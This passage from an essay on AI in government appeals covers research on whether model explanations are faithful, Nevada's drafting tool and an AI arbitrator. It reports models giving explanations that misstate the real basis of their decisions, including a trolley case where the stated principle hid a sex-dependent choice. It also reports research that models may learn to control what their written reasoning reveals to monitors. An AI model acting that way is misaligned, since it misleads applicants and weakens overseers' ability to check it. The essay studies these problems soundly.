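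Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a test closer to an applicant's situation. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help somebody predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models descriptions of people drawn from real data and asked them, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to quit, and why. A second model then had to guess how the first would answer for a slightly different person, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The researchers scored the explanations as follows:

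gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the guesser is right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30 per cent. The gain would be 100 per cent if the explanation made every guess correct, and zero if it made no difference.

The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so the explanations were informative but left most of the wrong guesses uncorrected. A model's explanations of its own answers were more useful than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its own workings that an outsider lacks.

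However, 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that every guesser got the next case wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. This suggested that the victims' sex was irrelevant, but when the researchers swapped the sexes, the model swerved into the men.

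The best models misled everyone in about 6 to 8 per cent of cases. If that carried over to refusal letters, an agency sending 10,000 would seriously mislead at least 600 people about how it decides. Mayne and colleagues found little sign that the explanations concealed prejudice in the models. In predictions of income, for instance, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed than when race or sex did. They think the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts.

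Language models can also write counterfactuals about their own answers. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether the changes that models proposed to a text reversed their answers. Models did better by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear benefit from size among commercial models, but they measured something different. An agency could test each counterfactual on the model before sending it and discard those that failed.

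Chains of thought may not remain informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing out any reasoning and how well they can control what their written reasoning shows. Both abilities make chains of thought less informative. Better basic training improved the first, and later stages of training could increase the second. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. However, Bakker and Anwar report in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) that rewarding models for reasoning that is informative about their answers made their reasoning and answers more consistent.

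Officials' reasons have the same weakness. The judges in the war crimes experiment never mentioned the defendant's character in their written reasons, though their decisions seemed to depend on it. This suggests that judges as a group left out the real reason, but the experiment can't show that any particular judge did, because each judge read about only one of the two defendants.

An applicant can question an official, who may admit something or change their mind, but she can't ask the official to forget the case and decide it again with one fact changed. She can rerun a model with one fact changed, if somebody gives her access. The faithfulness of a model's explanations is therefore less important than it first appears, because a rerun tests the model's behavior without relying on its explanation.

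### An appeal run by software

Suppose the housing agency wants software to handle appeals, and the law lets the agency waive the $30,000 income limit for hardship. The applicant who earned one dollar too much writes that one late shift put her over the limit, that rent takes most of her pay, and that the limit is unfair to people who work irregular overtime. The software could process her letter in six steps.

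The agency could take an open statement by using a language model to list the three points in her letter, then asking her whether it missed any. This would catch some misunderstandings before they affected the decision. The agency would still need staff for people who can't write such a letter.

Software can check her claims against payslips and the lease, if the agency has a legal right to see them. It should mark each claim as confirmed, contradicted or unconfirmed, so that a moving story isn't accepted without proof. For some claims, somebody will have to phone an employer or a hospital.

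Current models can usually recognise what a rule is for, but the experiments on exceptions suggest that by default they would give that purpose too little weight when deciding whether to apply the rule. The agency can correct this by giving the model examples of hardship that do and don't deserve a waiver, but someone with the authority to make policy has to choose the examples.

Departing from a rule is technically easy for a program, which only has to record a waiver, but whether it may do so depends entirely on the law. If the statute gives the power to an official personally, improving the model doesn't change that. On the reasoning of the Australian judges in *Pintarich*, a waiver that no person had considered might not count as a decision.

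The model can write a reply to every reason an applicant gives. To test whether the replies reflect how the decision was made, the agency could take a sample of letters, remove one reason at a time, and run the model again. If the model writes that it gave weight to an applicant's rent, but removing the rent never changes the result even in close cases, the reply doesn't describe how the decision was made.

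The program should send a case to an official when the result depends on a claim it can't confirm, when repeated runs disagree, or when it has no power to grant what the applicant deserves. Her third point, an objection to the limit itself, should go to the people who set the limit, preferably with a count of how many others have made the same objection.

Software can therefore do most of the reading, checking and writing, and can at least recommend an answer on hardship. It can't give itself the power to waive the limit, or be answerable in the sense Pasquale and Tasioulas care about. If the program wrongly refuses waivers for six months, an identifiable person must have the duty to explain this, reopen the cases and accept the consequences. That person needn't have read each letter. This will satisfy people who want accountability for the system, but not those who think every claimant is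 owed somebody's attention.

The agency would also have to control changes to the model. A new version might grant waivers to different people even though nobody had amended the rules. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that some updates should count as amendments to the rule a system applies and require the same procedure. He also proposes that agencies keep a file on each system's purpose, test results and versions. Without such records, an applicant might not be able to rerun her case on the model that refused her.

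### Nevada and AI arbitration

Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals covers only part of this procedure. The software writes its draft from the transcript of a hearing, so a person has already listened to the claimant. According to Pasquale, a referee who disagrees with the draft revises it, and the department investigates the discrepancy.

Investigating discrepancies is a sensible way to find faults in the software, but it gives a busy referee a reason to agree, because disagreeing takes more work than signing. The five-minute target adds to the pressure. At ordinary speaking speed, a one-hour hearing produces about 9,000 words, which take roughly 36 minutes to read. A referee who spends five minutes on a case can read the draft but not the transcript, so unless she conducted the hearing herself, she can't tell whether the draft leaves out the claimant's best point.

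A signature doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the text. Pasquale cites two US federal judges whose staff used generative AI to draft orders that misquoted state law, mentioned people who weren't in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants.

Nevada's five-minute figure was only a forecast of speed. To test the quality of the rulings, the department could ask experienced referees to decide a random sample of cases without seeing the drafts, then compare their decisions with the rulings. It could also plant mistakes in some drafts and count how many the referees catch.

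The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private disputes, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that the parties argue only in writing. Like Nevada's tool, it is closer to an automated clerk than an automated judge, because it drafts an award that a human arbitrator reviews before issuing.

An arbitrator's legal authority, though, comes from the parties' agreement to arbitrate. Two construction companies can decide that a cheap and quick ruling is worth some risk of error, but an unemployed person who appeals in Nevada has made no such agreement. Even excellent results in construction disputes would be weak evidence of how an automated system would handle pleas for exceptions, because those disputes mostly concern contracts, invoices and the quality of work, and both sides can usually document their case.

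Governments are likely to try more such systems. Caputo notes that US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact. Many of these have nothing to do with appeals, but they suggest the question may soon arise elsewhere.

### Helping people appeal

AI could also help the applicant. Caputo argues that modern problems require expert agencies, but the more expert an agency becomes, the less anyone outside it can understand and challenge what it does. Courts and legislatures responded by demanding records and procedures, which then became hard to understand themselves. He thinks AI could make agencies' decisions easier to understand by translating technical material into ordinary language, pointing out the assumptions behind a decision and letting the public ask questions about records too long for them to read.

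Most of Caputo's examples concern regulations and courts, but the argument also applies to a single refusal. A language model could read the borrower's letter and file, find that the bank counted four missed payments, and ask whether anything unusual happened in those months. It could then suggest which changes to test, and draft the appeal. Huang and Grote want caseworkers to do much of this, but a model could do it cheaply enough for every applicant to have the help. Ideally, somebody other than the bank would supply it, since the bank's own assistant might steer the borrower towards a better-paid job.

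Whether AI help with appeals reduces mistakes overall depends on who uses it. In the invented agency that wrongly refuses 500 of 10,000 people, review removed 45 more errors than it added. If AI help doubled the appeal rates of both the wrongly and the correctly refused, to 80 and 20 per cent, the net gain would double to 90. But if it raised both rates by 20 percentage points, to 60 and 30 per cent, reviewers would correct 210 wrongful refusals and wrongly approve 285 people. The agency would end up with 75 more errors than if nobody had appealed.

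An honest assistant might improve those figures by telling people when they have no case. But it could also help them make a case look stronger than it is. Reviewers could then no longer treat a detailed, well-organised letter as a sign of a genuine grievance, and would have to spend more time confirming hospital stays and checking payslips.
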